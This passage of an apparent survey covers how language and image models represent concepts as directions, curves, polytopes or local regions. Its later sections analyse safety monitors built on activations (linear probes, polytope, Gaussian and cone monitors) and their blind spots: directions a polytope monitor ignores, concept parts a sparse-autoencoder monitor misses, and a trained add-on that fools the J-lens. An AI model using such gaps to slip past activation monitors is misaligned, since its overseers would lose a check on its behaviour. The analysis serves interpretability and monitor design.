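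Their second hypothesis is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of two vectors depends only on the distance d between the values. If the cosine is g(d²), where g(0) = 1 and g decreases from there, then

|φ(z) − φ(z′)|² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)·d².

A short step along the curve therefore has length √(−2g′(0)) times d. These steps add up, so distance along the curve is proportional to distance between the values, even for values that are far apart, while straight-line distance generally isn't. On the weekday circle, each day adds 0.90 to the distance along the arc, so Thursday is three times as far from Monday as Tuesday is when measured along the arc, but only 2.25 times as far in a straight line.

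Modell and colleagues tested the theory on an OpenAI model that turns texts into vectors and on GPT-2 small. In the OpenAI model, distances along the loop of dates correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between them. The evidence for colours was weaker. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lay along a curve in almost perfect order, but recent years were too far apart. The correlation reached 0.99 after the researchers replaced each year with the logarithm of its distance from 2019, when GPT-2 came out. They chose this scale after the simpler one had failed, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. They made no interventions, so the results show that the models contain the curves but not that the models use them.

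Curves may be useful, according to the theory, because bending a concept through more dimensions lets a linear probe read more from it. For example, bending can supply the extra direction that a probe needs to detect "lukewarm". Suppose a model represents a temperature z, from 0 for cold to 1 for hot, as the point (z, z²). A linear probe can then compute the score z − z², which is 0.25 in the middle and 0 at both ends, and a threshold of 0.1875 picks out every temperature between 0.25 and 0.75.

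The small extra coordinates in the weekday example help in the same way, though a model wouldn't need seven of them, because a loop that bends through six dimensions is enough to make any group of the seven days separable from the rest. Modell and colleagues found that the weekday circle in Mistral 7B does bend. The days also move up and down in a third dimension, which the usual flat picture doesn't show.

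### Counting characters in a line

Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks character counts along a curve, which shows how a model can use curvature. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes this curve in a study of how the model places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than individual characters, so it has to add up the tokens' lengths to track how much of the line it has used.

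The model represents the running count on a curve in a subspace with a few dimensions. A straight line would need just one dimension, but neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart unless the line were very long. Giving each count its own direction would make them easy to tell apart but use far more dimensions. A curve that winds through a few dimensions is a compromise between these two options.

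Attention modules then twist the curve to compare the count with the line width, which gives the number of characters left. The model represents this number, r, and the length of the next word, l, in perpendicular directions. The next word fits if r − l is at least 0, so the boundary between fitting and not fitting is flat. The researchers confirmed with interventions that the model uses the curve in this way. This is a clear case of a model computing with curved representations and producing a result that a linear step can read.

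### Curves as sums of directions

A curve need not conflict with the claim that an activation is a sum of concept vectors. Every point on the weekday circle has the form

h = b + x₁v₁ + x₂v₂, with x₁ = cos θ and x₂ = sin θ,

where b is the circle's centre and θ is the angle for the day. This is the equation of the linear representation hypothesis with two concepts, except that the strengths x₁ and x₂ can't vary freely. If they could take any values between −1 and 1, the activations would fill a square. They trace a circle because x₁² + x₂² is always 1.

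Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) say in *How to Track Your Tangent Space* that, in general, heavily correlated strengths can turn linear features into curved structures. "Correlated" has to mean "dependent" here, because the ordinary correlation between x₁ and x₂ is zero over a full circle.

Mackey and colleagues credit the idea to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), which examines how a sparse autoencoder describes a curve with straight directions. It could use a small group of directions that together span the whole curve, or give each stretch of the curve its own direction, such as one for each weekday. In Llama 3.1 8B, five types of sparse autoencoder did something in between, spreading each curve over many directions that partly duplicated one another. Among the directions for calendar years, some responded to the last digit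 and others to the decade.

A single direction from a sparse autoencoder may therefore cover only part of a concept, and a monitor that uses it could miss the rest. To find directions that belong together, Bhalla and colleagues looked for ones that were active together unusually often or unusually rarely. This worked better than grouping directions that point the same way, as Engels and colleagues had done, so the earlier search may well have missed some curves. The new method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

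### Steering along a curve

A linear probe can thus still read a curved concept, and a monitor that only has to detect the concept may lose little by treating it as flat. Problems arise in tasks that depend on what lies between the known examples, most clearly in steering. Steering in a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes close to the circle's centre, far from any day.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight paths with curved ones in Llama 3.1 8B. For weekdays, months, letters and ages, they averaged the model's activations for each answer, such as "Wednesday", and fitted a smooth curve through each set of averages. They then moved the model's activation from one value to another in 50 steps and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers.

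Along the curve, the most likely answer passed through the values in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight path, probability jumped between values that weren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single value. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the probabilities strayed from those the model produces without intervention. On average, they strayed 2.8 times as far along straight paths as along curved ones.

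Following the curve keeps a model's behaviour more natural, but it may not be the best way to make a model produce a concept. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods of finding a concept's shape on four models, using animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years as the concepts. They picked random points from each method's shape and mixed them into the model's activations while it wrote. Points from a good shape for "animals" should make the model write only about animals, and different points should produce different animals.

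The most reliable shapes were flat subspaces that didn't have to pass through the origin. They did better than single directions and subspaces through the origin, mostly because they started from the concept's average activation. This makes sense for the weekday circle, because if its centre b is far from the origin, points near the origin lack what all seven days have in common, even if the directions v₁ and v₂ fit well.

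Fitted curves were competitive with the best methods, but the benchmark could test them only on days and years, because animals and countries have no natural order for a curve to follow. No method consistently did better than asking for the concept in the prompt.

### Is there anything between the days?

A curve fitted through seven averages also contains the points between them, whether or not the model ever produces those points. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the points in between are meaningful. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Tuesday" moved the activation towards Monday, and "very late on Tuesday" moved it towards Wednesday.

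In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in more detail and found little support for it. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times did shift the activation around the circle, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much. They also gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for "Wednesday" halfway to the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02, whereas a movement of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. The model does represent the time of day, but almost entirely outside the plane of the circle.

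They also steered the model around the circle at layer 2 and watched the effect at layer 28. The output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. This resembles the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found between pairs of prompts. Wurgaft's team had seen smooth changes, but they intervened at layer 28, close to the output, where few layers remained to sharpen the differences. Part of the step-like pattern comes from the model's tendency to predict the names of days, though a weaker pattern remained after the researchers removed those names from the output.

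So the weekday "curve" is probably seven separate clusters arranged in a circle. Weekdays have only seven values, so the same may not be true of continuous concepts such as age or colour, which Gupta and colleagues leave to future work.

In the simplified example, a probe can use any threshold between 0.22 and 0.90 to separate the weekend from the other days equally well. The choice hardly matters if nothing lies between Sunday and Monday. But if a concept has in-between values, different thresholds classify them differently, and training examples from the two ends can't show which threshold is right.

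### What a score says about strength

People often want a probe's score to measure how strongly a concept is present. On a curve, equal changes in a concept need not produce equal changes in the score. In the table of weekdays, moving one day further from the weekend lowers the score by 0.68, then by 0.85 and then by 0.38, so the days are in the right order but unevenly spaced. If the curve bends back, even the order can be wrong. For example, a probe along the direction (1, 0) scores Monday highest and gives Tuesday and Sunday the same score, although Tuesday comes after Monday and Sunday comes before it.

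Uncertainty makes the score harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and found that doubt mostly moved the activation towards the centre, along the line for one of the days. They had thought it might move the activation along the arc between the two days. An even split between two days reduced the distance from the centre by 21 to 27%.

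Suppose the activation for an uncertain Saturday lies at Saturday's angle but only 0.6 from the centre. Its weekend score is 0.54, just under the threshold, so the probe misses it. At 0.25 from the centre, it would have the same score as a definite Friday. Two linear probes, one for each coordinate of the plane, would distinguish the uncertain Saturday from the definite Friday, because the angle gives the day and the distance from the centre gives the confidence. But calculating the angle and distance from the two scores requires a nonlinear step, which a single linear probe can't perform.

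The surrounding text also moves the whole circle. Gupta and colleagues found that, in excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day were typically scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius. In the example, a shift of 0.34 in the wrong direction is enough to move Saturday across the weekend boundary. Most of the scatter came from shifts that affected all seven days alike. When they swapped each of the seven days into the same excerpt and subtracted the average, the scatter fell to 0.23. A probe that uses dimensions outside the plane might correct for some of these shifts.

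Correcting for context may be harder when a concept covers more varied words. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in prompts that drew attention to, for example, the feelings each word evokes. Changing the prompt moved each word in its own direction, and no single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variation in these movements. The movements in one model helped to predict those in another, so they weren't random. But subtracting one common shift, which works well for weekdays, would leave most of the variation in place.

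## Can one account cover directions, regions and curves?

No single account neatly fits how Llama 3.1 8B represents the weekdays. They look like separate regions arranged along a curve, and a change of context shifts them all much as adding a direction would. Three recent proposals allow for more than one of these shapes. The first treats each activation as a sum of points from convex regions, the second divides the activation space into thousands of small regions, and the third splits each activation into a straight part and a curved part.

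### Adding points from polytopes

Attention modules compute weighted averages, and a weighted average of points lies in their convex hull. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of activations on this fact, called the Minkowski representation hypothesis. The name comes from the *Minkowski sum* of two sets, which contains every point you can get by adding a point from one set to a point from the other.

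The theory replaces directions with *archetypes*, which are landmark points such as a typical rabbit among animals or pure brown among colours. The activation for a patch of a rabbit photograph might be the sum of a mixture of animals that is mostly rabbit, a mixture of colours that is mostly brown, and a mixture of textures that is mostly fluffy.

Formally, there is a list of archetypes, longer than the number of dimensions, divided into m groups called tiles. The polytope Pᵢ contains every weighted average of the archetypes in tile i, with weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. The definition then has two parts:

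1. The activation space is the Minkowski sum of P₁, P₂, ..., Pₘ.
2. Each activation is the sum of one point from each of only a few of these polytopes.

The two parts don't quite agree, since the first adds a point from every polytope and the second adds points from only a few. Fel and colleagues reconcile them by letting different inputs select different polytopes, which makes the activation space a union of several smaller sums. This union may not be convex, even though each sum is.

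The proof that attention produces this geometry has two steps. An attention module contains several *heads* that work in parallel. Each head computes a value vector v for every token it attends to, and outputs

y = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + ... + αₙvₙ.

Softmax makes the weights α positive and sum to 1, so y lies in the convex hull of the value vectors, which is a polytope. In the second step, the module multiplies each head's output by a matrix, which maps that head's polytope to another polytope, and adds the results. The total is a sum of one point from each of these new polytopes, so it lies in their Minkowski sum.

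For example, suppose one head has the value vectors (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2), with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. It outputs (1, 0.5). A second head gives equal weight to (0, 0) and (1, 1), and outputs (0.5, 0.5). The two outputs add up to (1.5, 1). If the weights change, the first head's output still stays in a triangle and the second head's output stays on a line segment. Their sum therefore stays in a pentagon with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (5, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 2).

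This proves less than the hypothesis claims. A head computes its value vectors from the input, so the corners change with every new picture or text, whereas the hypothesis requires one list of archetypes for all inputs. The proof also covers only what attention adds to the residual stream, not what was already there or what the MLPs, which are nonlinear, add. Finally, any bounded set of points fits inside some polytope, so the claim is informative only if a few shared archetypes are enough.

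Fel and colleagues also prove that the outputs fill the whole Minkowski sum if each head can produce any set of positive weights. The model they studied doesn't meet this condition. Its heads compute weights for 261 tokens using queries of only 64 numbers, so they can't produce most sets of weights.

### Evidence from an image model

That model is DINOv2, an image model Meta trained on unlabelled pictures. Fel and colleagues took its last-layer activations for ImageNet photographs and compared two paths from one token's activation to another's. The straight line soon moved away from the data, while a path through neighbouring activations stayed close to the data throughout.

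They count this in favour of their hypothesis, but at first sight it is evidence against it, because a Minkowski sum of convex sets is convex. If x = p₁ + ... + pₘ and y = q₁ + ... + qₘ, with pᵢ and qᵢ both in Pᵢ, then

tx + (1 − t)y = (tp₁ + (1 − t)q₁) + ... + (tpₘ + (1 − t)qₘ),

and every term on the right is in its own polytope. If activations filled the whole sum, a straight path between two of them would never leave the region they fill.

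The result can still fit the hypothesis if different tokens use different tiles. Suppose a head has four value vectors at the corners of a square, and it always mixes either the top two or the bottom two. Its outputs then lie on the top and bottom edges, and a straight path from one edge to the other crosses the empty middle. Fel and colleagues prove more generally that a head that attends to different subsets of tokens produces a union of smaller polytopes. The activations could also fill only part of the sum. In either case, the activations form a non-convex set made of convex pieces.

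The measurement is also a poor test of convexity. In a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, two random points are usually about 1.4 apart, and the data points nearest their midpoint are still about 0.7 away from it. The straight path between the two points therefore strays far from the data, even though the ball is convex and contains the whole path. The route through neighbours stays close to the data almost automatically, because it is made of data points.

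The second piece of evidence comes from archetypal analysis, which rebuilds each activation as a weighted average of a few fitted points called archetypes. About ten archetypes per picture rebuilt the tokens at least as accurately as a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 directions, eight of them active for each token. This is striking because weighted averages are much more restrictive than free sums. But archetypal analysis used new archetypes for each picture, while the sparse autoencoder used one dictionary for all of them. Weighted averages of ten points also lie in a flat subspace of at most nine dimensions, and the best such subspace for the same picture would fit at least as well. So the result is good evidence that the tokens of one picture vary in only a few directions, but weak evidence that they fill a polytope, and it doesn't show that pictures share archetypes.

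Fel and colleagues also found that archetypes tended to be active in groups. Tiles would produce this pattern, but so could concepts that often occur together. DINOv2 may also be a favourable case for the hypothesis, because its training compares pictures with 128,000 learned prototypes, which could encourage mixtures of landmarks. Language models have no such step. Fel and colleagues call the hypothesis a working one, describe the evidence as preliminary, and say that several geometries could produce the same patterns.

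Even if the hypothesis is true, it may not be possible to identify the pieces from a layer's activations. For example, the Minkowski sum of the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and its mirror image, with corners (0, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), is a hexagon. But the same hexagon is the sum of three line segments with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). Someone who saw only the hexagon couldn't tell whether the model had two concepts with three archetypes each or three concepts with two archetypes each.

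Fel and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is the general rule. Their example is a rectangle, whose sides can be split into shorter segments in infinitely many ways. Some shapes are exceptions, such as a triangle, which is only a sum of smaller triangles of the same shape, but nothing guarantees that a model's activations form one of these exceptions. Fel and colleagues suggest looking at attention weights and earlier layers, which show how the model formed the sum.

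### Thousands of local regions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, start from the data instead of the architecture. They describe activation space as a collection of overlapping clouds, each with its own centre and its own directions, using a statistical model called a *mixture of factor analyzers*. To generate an activation, the model picks a region k with probability πₖ and computes

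x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

Here μₖ is the region's centre, z is a list of ten random numbers drawn from a bell curve, the ten columns of Wₖ are the main directions in which the region varies, and ε is random noise in each coordinate. Bayes's theorem then gives the probability that a given activation came from each region.

The researchers fitted these models to two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. Each fit used 100 million activations and no concept labels. Some regions were narrow, such as one in Llama that covered uses of the word "National" and whose directions separated sports leagues from government committees. Others were broad, such as one for genres of film and television. As the number of regions increased, most of Gemma's became narrow, while most of Llama's stayed broad.

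Broad concepts often covered several neighbouring regions. Happiness and surprise, for example, had separate regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions and asked a language model whether each one shared a theme with its three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour shared the theme in 61% of cases, at least two did in 36%, and all three did in 20%.

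The activations where one cloud's density exceeds a given level form an ellipsoid, which is convex, but the union of two ellipsoids usually isn't. A single cloud's region can also be non-convex if it consists of the activations for which that cloud is the most probable source. Suppose two equally common clouds on a line are both centred at 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The narrow cloud is the more probable source within about 1.57 of the centre, and the wide one is more probable on both sides, so the wide cloud's region is in two pieces. Hernández-Conde's example of dogs surrounding foxes works the same way.

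Shafran and colleagues also tested whether the regions help find where a model stores a given piece of information. The benchmark they used checks whether replacing part of an activation changes the model's answer as intended, such as which continent it says a city is in. The table gives the accuracy for Gemma first and Llama second. The last column is for a leading method that learns from labelled examples where the information is stored.

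| Information | Sparse autoencoder | Local regions | Method trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7, 70.6 | 85.7, 81.6 | 84.2, 81.1 |
| Language | 58.9, 56.8 | 64.0, 67.3 | 69.7, 69.1 |
| Country | 56.1, 57.6 | 60.0, 62.8 | 67.7, 64.1 |
| Position of the answer in a multiple-choice question | 64.9, 65.6 | 80.2, 70.5 | 92.0, 91.7 |

The local regions beat the sparse autoencoder every time, but they may have had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the benchmark's own training data. A further test on Gemma is more informative about shape. Using only the regions' centres, and ignoring the directions within them, gave nearly the same accuracy for continent, language and country but cut the multiple-choice score from 80 to 39. Some information apparently depends on which region an activation is in, and some on where it lies within the region. A concept of the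 second kind could be a direction that has its meaning only within a particular region.

To steer the model, they moved the activation x part of the way to a region's centre μ, giving (1 − α)x + αμ, with α between 0 and 1. A second language model scored the resulting text for fluency and for how well it expressed the concept. On Gemma, the median score was roughly twice that of sparse autoencoder directions, and on Llama about a third higher, except at layer 8. Prompting and a steering method trained on labelled examples scored higher still. The success of steering towards a point also fits the Minkowski hypothesis, since archetypes are points, but it doesn't show that the region around the point is convex.

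The same method gives a clear example of a concept that probably needs several regions. In *Through the LENS*, Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) fitted 8,192 regions to each of several layers in two models that take both pictures and text. They called a region mixed if neither pictures nor text made up 80% of it. LLaVA-1.5-7B had no mixed regions at layer 8, 55 at layer 16 and 472 at layer 29. One mixed region contained pictures of rockets and text about space launches. At layer 8, a concept such as "rocket" would generally need at least one region for pictures and another for words. But mixing doesn't always increase with depth. Qwen3-VL-8B had 464 mixed regions at layer 9, 61 at layer 18 and 128 at layer 27.

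A test that allows only one region per concept may therefore underrate this approach. MAXBENCH, for example, included it among its methods for finding a concept's shape, but Appapogu and colleagues used only the single region that best distinguished examples of the concept from other activations. But enough small ellipsoids can approximate almost any shape, so the claim that a concept is a union of regions isn't very informative unless the number of regions is small.

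### Separating straight parts from curved ones

The third proposal keeps directions and adds curves. Bhalla and colleagues write an activation as a sum of a few points, each from its own curve or surface. If one of these curves is a straight ray from the origin, its point is a positive multiple of one direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which the points all come from rays. Bhalla and colleagues use this equation as a model to reason with and don't claim that it holds in networks.

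In November 2026, Mackey and colleagues proposed a way to tell the two kinds of piece apart without first finding them. Their method uses the *tangent space* at an activation, which contains the directions in which the activation can move while staying on the manifold. If a concept contributes 3c to an activation, a small change in its strength moves the activation along c, so the contribution lies in the tangent space. On a circle centred at the origin, every small movement is at right angles to the line from the origin to the point, so the point has no component in the tangent space.

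Suppose an activation is (3, 0.6, 0.8), where the first number is the strength of a linear concept and the other two give a position on a circle. The activation can move in the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, −0.8, 0.6), which span the tangent space. Its component in that space is (3, 0, 0), the linear part. The remainder, (0, 0.6, 0.8), is the curved part.

Mackey and colleagues checked this on a small network whose geometry they could work out. The network had learned to add numbers modulo 53, using two circles, and to reproduce a list of eight other numbers, which it stored along directions. When they kept only the tangent part, the network could still reproduce the list, but its addition was no better than guessing. Keeping only the remainder had the opposite effect. This was an easy case because the circles were nearly perfect and the network had enough dimensions to keep the two tasks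 apart.

The researchers then tested Qwen-2.5 7B, OLMo-2 7B and Llama-3.2 3B using the J-lens, a tool that estimates which words an activation will make the model more likely to produce. For Qwen, the tangent part alone gave better readings than the whole activation on five of six sets of tests, and equally good readings on the sixth, poetry. The tangent part also gave better readings for the other two models on foreign languages, typing errors and word associations. But on arithmetic, OLMo's readings improved when the researchers kept only the curved part, and Llama's got worse with either part alone.

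These results suggest that most of what the J-lens can read is stored along directions, with arithmetic as an exception. But the J-lens is a linear map from activations to word scores, so it may be better at reading linear information than curved information.

The split also doesn't measure whether a concept is convex. A solid disc centred on the origin lies in its own tangent space, as a ray does, because points inside it can move in any direction in the plane. The split would count the disc as linear, although no flat boundary separates it from everything around it. The result also depends on the origin. If a circle of radius 1 is centred at (5, 0), the tangent at its top point, (5, 1), is horizontal, so nearly all of the activation there counts as linear. Mackey and colleagues argue that the architecture makes the origin meaningful, since models rescale activations relative to it, but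 convexity doesn't depend on where the origin is.

They warn that the J-lens can give misleading results because it relies partly on how the model would respond to activations that never occur. Someone can change those responses without changing the model's behaviour. Mackey and colleagues trained a small add-on for Llama that made the J-lens rank "toaster" first and "banana" 83rd on a sentence about bananas, while the model's most likely continuation stayed the same. This particular trick doesn't work on a linear probe, because a probe uses only the activations the model produces.

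### Finding the shape one looks for

Like many tools, the J-lens suits some geometries better than others. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that every sparse autoencoder has this problem. Each direction in its dictionary is active for some activations and inactive for others, and the formula that determines when a direction is active also determines the shape of the region those activations form.

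The standard sparse autoencoder, which uses ReLU, computes w·x + b for each direction and sets negative results to zero, so each direction is active on a half-space. The same is true of JumpReLU, which has a higher threshold. TopK keeps only the k directions with the highest scores, so it works best for concepts that differ in angle as seen from the origin. It also uses the same number of directions for every activation, however complex the concept is.

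Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, SpaDE, that replaces directions with prototypes. It scores prototype wⱼ as vⱼ = −λ|x − wⱼ|², where λ sets how local the regions are. A step called sparsemax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, many of them zero. Prototype i is active exactly when

max(v₁ − vᵢ, 0) + max(v₂ − vᵢ, 0) + ... < 1.

As in the nearest-prototype argument, the squared length of x cancels in each difference, leaving a linear function of x. Along a straight segment, a sum of this kind never rises above the larger of its two end values. If the sum is below 1 at both ends, it is below 1 everywhere between them, so the active region is convex. A SpaDE prototype therefore has a convex region whatever the data look like, as do the classes at a classifier's last layer.

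In an experiment with clusters of points in a plane, ReLU and JumpReLU each had a direction that perfectly identified a cluster separable from the others by a line. For a cluster that no line could separate, their best directions had F1 scores of at most 0.5, where 1 is perfect. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters. On DINOv2's activations for ten classes of image, SpaDE's best prototypes also matched the classes most closely, with perfect matches for a few, including French horns and gas pumps. This is evidence that compact regions suit these classes better than half-spaces do. It doesn't show that the classes aren't linearly separable, because a sparse autoencoder learns without labels, and a probe trained on the same classes might find a flat boundary that the autoencoder missed.

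Bhalla and colleagues saw the same effect in a language model. They sampled points in the space around Llama 3.1 8B's representations of the weekdays and recorded which sparse autoencoder direction was most active at each point. Given the same activations, the standard sparse autoencoder divided the space roughly along flat boundaries, while the TopK version divided it by angle.

A search for polytopes has a similar risk. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one in Gemma 2 9B. The method groups related directions from a sparse autoencoder, fits a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent) to each group, and prioritizes the groups that fit best. With enough groups, some will fit well by chance. The method therefore also tests whether a position in the simplex predicts the text and whether changing it affects the model. Passing these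 tests is much better evidence than a good fit alone, because a group could fit well and still fail them.

### Where the proposals disagree

A sum of pieces can cover directions, regions and curves if each piece can be a ray, a polytope or a curve. But an equation this general rules out very little. The narrower proposals are more useful because they make different predictions.

| Account | What a concept is | Is the midpoint of two examples also an example? | What happens when steering goes further? |
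|---|---|---|---|
| Direction with a threshold | A half-space | Always | The concept keeps getting stronger |
| Minkowski hypothesis | The area around an archetype or a few archetypes | Yes, if both examples use the same tiles | The concept is strongest at the archetype, then fades |
| Local regions | One region or several neighbours | Yes within one ellipsoid, but not always between two | The activation leaves the region |
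| Rays and curves | A ray or a curved piece | Yes on a ray, usually not on a curve | It works along a ray but leaves a curve |

The steering predictions are hard to test. Fel and colleagues point out that steering with sparse autoencoder directions stops helping, or starts to do harm, when the push is too strong, as expected if concepts were points. But a very large push moves the activation far from any that the later layers received in training, so steering could also fail if the concept were a direction.

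The midpoint is a better test, because it lies between activations the model does produce. For example, a model might classify two requests for phishing emails and one for malware as harmful. If harm is a half-space in the middle layers, the model should also classify the midpoint of each pair as harmful. If phishing and malware occupy separate regions, the midpoint between the two phishing requests should still count as harmful, but the midpoints between phishing and malware might not.

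## What shape does each kind of monitor assume?

A linear probe flags a half-space, so if it flags activations for both phishing and malware, it also flags the points between them, even if those points represent something harmless. Other monitors can flag separate regions or regions with curved boundaries, so choosing a monitor partly means guessing where harmful activations lie.

The assumption that *harmful is convex* is easy to confuse with the assumption that *safe is convex*. If harmful is convex, harmful activations fill a single region without dents, and harmless ones may lie all around it. If safe is convex, the harmless activations fill such a region, and harmful ones may lie outside it in any number of directions. Both assumptions can be true only if the boundary between harmful and harmless activations is flat, which is what a linear probe assumes.

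### An example with two kinds of harm

Suppose each activation is a single number. Harmless activations have a mean of 0, and two equally common kinds of harm, phishing and malware, have means of +3 and −3. All three follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

A linear probe that flags everything above 1.5 catches 93% of the phishing but almost none of the malware. Overall, it catches about 47% of the harm, with a false alarm rate of 6.7%. More training data wouldn't help. Harmful and harmless activations both average 0, so the difference between the averages gives no direction to use.

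A monitor that assumes the safe region is convex can flag both tails instead. Flagging everything above 1.83 or below −1.83 gives the same false alarm rate and catches about 88% of the harm.

If we swap the labels, so that the harmful activations are centred at 0 and two kinds of harmless activation at +3 and −3, flagging everything between −1.5 and 1.5 catches 87% of the harmful activations, again with 6.7% false alarms. The two-tailed monitor would catch only 6.7% of the harmful activations and flag 88% of the harmless ones.

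A linear probe can still detect two separate kinds of harm if they share a direction. Suppose we keep the original labels and add a second coordinate, with a mean of 3 for both kinds of harm, a mean of 0 for harmless activations and the same spread as before. A linear probe on the second coordinate alone catches 93% of both kinds, with 6.7% false alarms. It works because phishing and malware now share a direction, even though they are as far apart as they were. According to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), earlier research found that the directions for harmfulness differ between categories of risk. Different directions can still have a component in common, as (3, 3) and (−3, 3) do in their second coordinate.

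Even then, a second probe helps. With one linear probe pointing towards (3, 3) and another towards (−3, 3), a monitor that flags whatever either detects catches about 99% of the harm at the same false alarm rate.

### Decision rules and shapes

| Monitor | Flags an activation h if | Which set is convex? | Far from all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear probe | w·h + b is above 0 | Both | Flags half of all directions |
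| Several linear probes, or a polytope around safe activations | Any of the scores is above 0 | Unflagged | Flags every direction that raises one of the scores |
| Cone around harmful activations | Seen from the cone's tip, h is within a set angle of its axis | Flagged | Flags only directions inside the cone |
| Distance to a harmless prototype or Gaussian | The distance is above a limit | Unflagged | Flags everything |
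| Distance to a harmful prototype or Gaussian | The distance is below a limit | Flagged | Flags nothing |
| Polynomial probe | A polynomial in h is above 0 | Depends on training | The highest powers decide |
| Small neural network | The network's output is above 0 | Depends on training | Flags some directions and not others, very confidently |

### Monitors that bet on a convex safe region

Suppose a company trains one linear probe for each kind of harm and flags an activation if any probe fires. An activation goes unflagged only if it is on the harmless side of every boundary, so the unflagged set is an intersection of half-spaces. A monitor that fits a polytope around safe activations uses the same rule, though it may be trained differently.

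*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) trains all the faces of the polytope together. Each harmless example has to be on the safe side of every face, with some margin, but a harmful example only has to be beyond one face, which the algorithm picks. The training examples weren't labelled by type of harm, yet some faces specialised. One responded most to words about kidnapping and another to words about bullying.

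Chen and colleagues expect a convex safe region based on the theory of decisions under constraints. Suppose several ways of behaving each keep an expected cost, such as harm to users, below a limit. Choosing among them at random also keeps it below the limit, because the resulting expected cost is a weighted average of their expected costs. If costs are linear in some features of behaviour, the average features that satisfy the limit form a convex set. But this argument is about averages over whole courses of behaviour, so it doesn't show that the activations for individual safe answers form a convex set. For that step, they rely on the linear representation hypothesis.

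They also usually pass activations through an encoder, a linear layer followed by a ReLU, before applying the polytope. The safe region is then convex in the encoder's output but not necessarily in activation space. Suppose h is a single number and the encoder outputs ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), which sum to |h|. Requiring the sum to be at least 2 is a single linear constraint on the output, but it splits the safe values of h into two separate pieces, h ≤ −2 and h ≥ 2. A polytope with an encoder therefore assumes much less about the shape of the safe region in activation space than a polytope without one.

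Without an encoder, a polytope with few faces doesn't fully surround the safe activations. Enclosing a bounded region in d dimensions takes at least d + 1 half-spaces, or 4,097 for a model with 4,096 numbers per activation. Chen and colleagues tried up to 60 faces, which leaves at least 4,036 independent directions in which an activation can move any distance without changing its score on any face. The monitor would miss a new kind of harm that shifted safe activations only in those directions.

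Monitors based on distance do enclose the safe region. The simplest flags everything more than a set distance from a harmless prototype, so the unflagged set is a ball. A Gaussian monitor fits a bell-shaped cloud, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, to harmless activations and flags h if

(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) > c.

If the coordinates are independent, the left side is the sum of the squared deviations from the mean, each divided by that coordinate's variance. The unflagged set is an ellipsoid. The monitor flags anything far enough from the mean in any direction, so it can catch kinds of harm that nobody had thought of. But it would flag an unfamiliar harmless request just as readily, because it detects unfamiliarity rather than harm.

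Harmless activations may form several clusters. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that measure how far an image classifier's activation is from the nearest class mean or the nearest training examples. The activations they don't flag form a union of ellipsoids or balls, which usually isn't convex. The paper's own method puts a box around each cluster and counts how many coordinates of a new activation fall outside the best-fitting box.

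Tolerating a few coordinates outside their limits makes sense, because with thousands of coordinates even a familiar input will often break a limit somewhere. But this makes the accepted region non-convex. If two coordinates should both be between −1 and 1, and the monitor tolerates one violation, the accepted region is a cross that extends forever along both axes. It contains (10, 0) and (0, 10) but not their midpoint, (5, 5).

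### Monitors that bet on a convex harmful region

A monitor can also flag everything within a set distance of a harmful prototype. The flagged region is then a ball, so a more extreme version of a known harm could go unflagged because it is too far from the prototype.

A cone avoids this. Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, give each cone a tip a, an axis u of length 1 and an angle α, and flag h if

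(h − a)·u > |h − a| cos α.

The monitor flags a vector h when the line from the cone's tip to h makes an angle of less than α with the cone's axis. The rule is applied to the output of a sparse autoencoder rather than to raw activations. When α is below 90 degrees, the cone is convex and the region outside it is not. When α is 90 degrees, cos α is 0 and the rule becomes a linear probe. With several cones, the monitor flags anything inside any of them, so the flagged set usually isn't convex.

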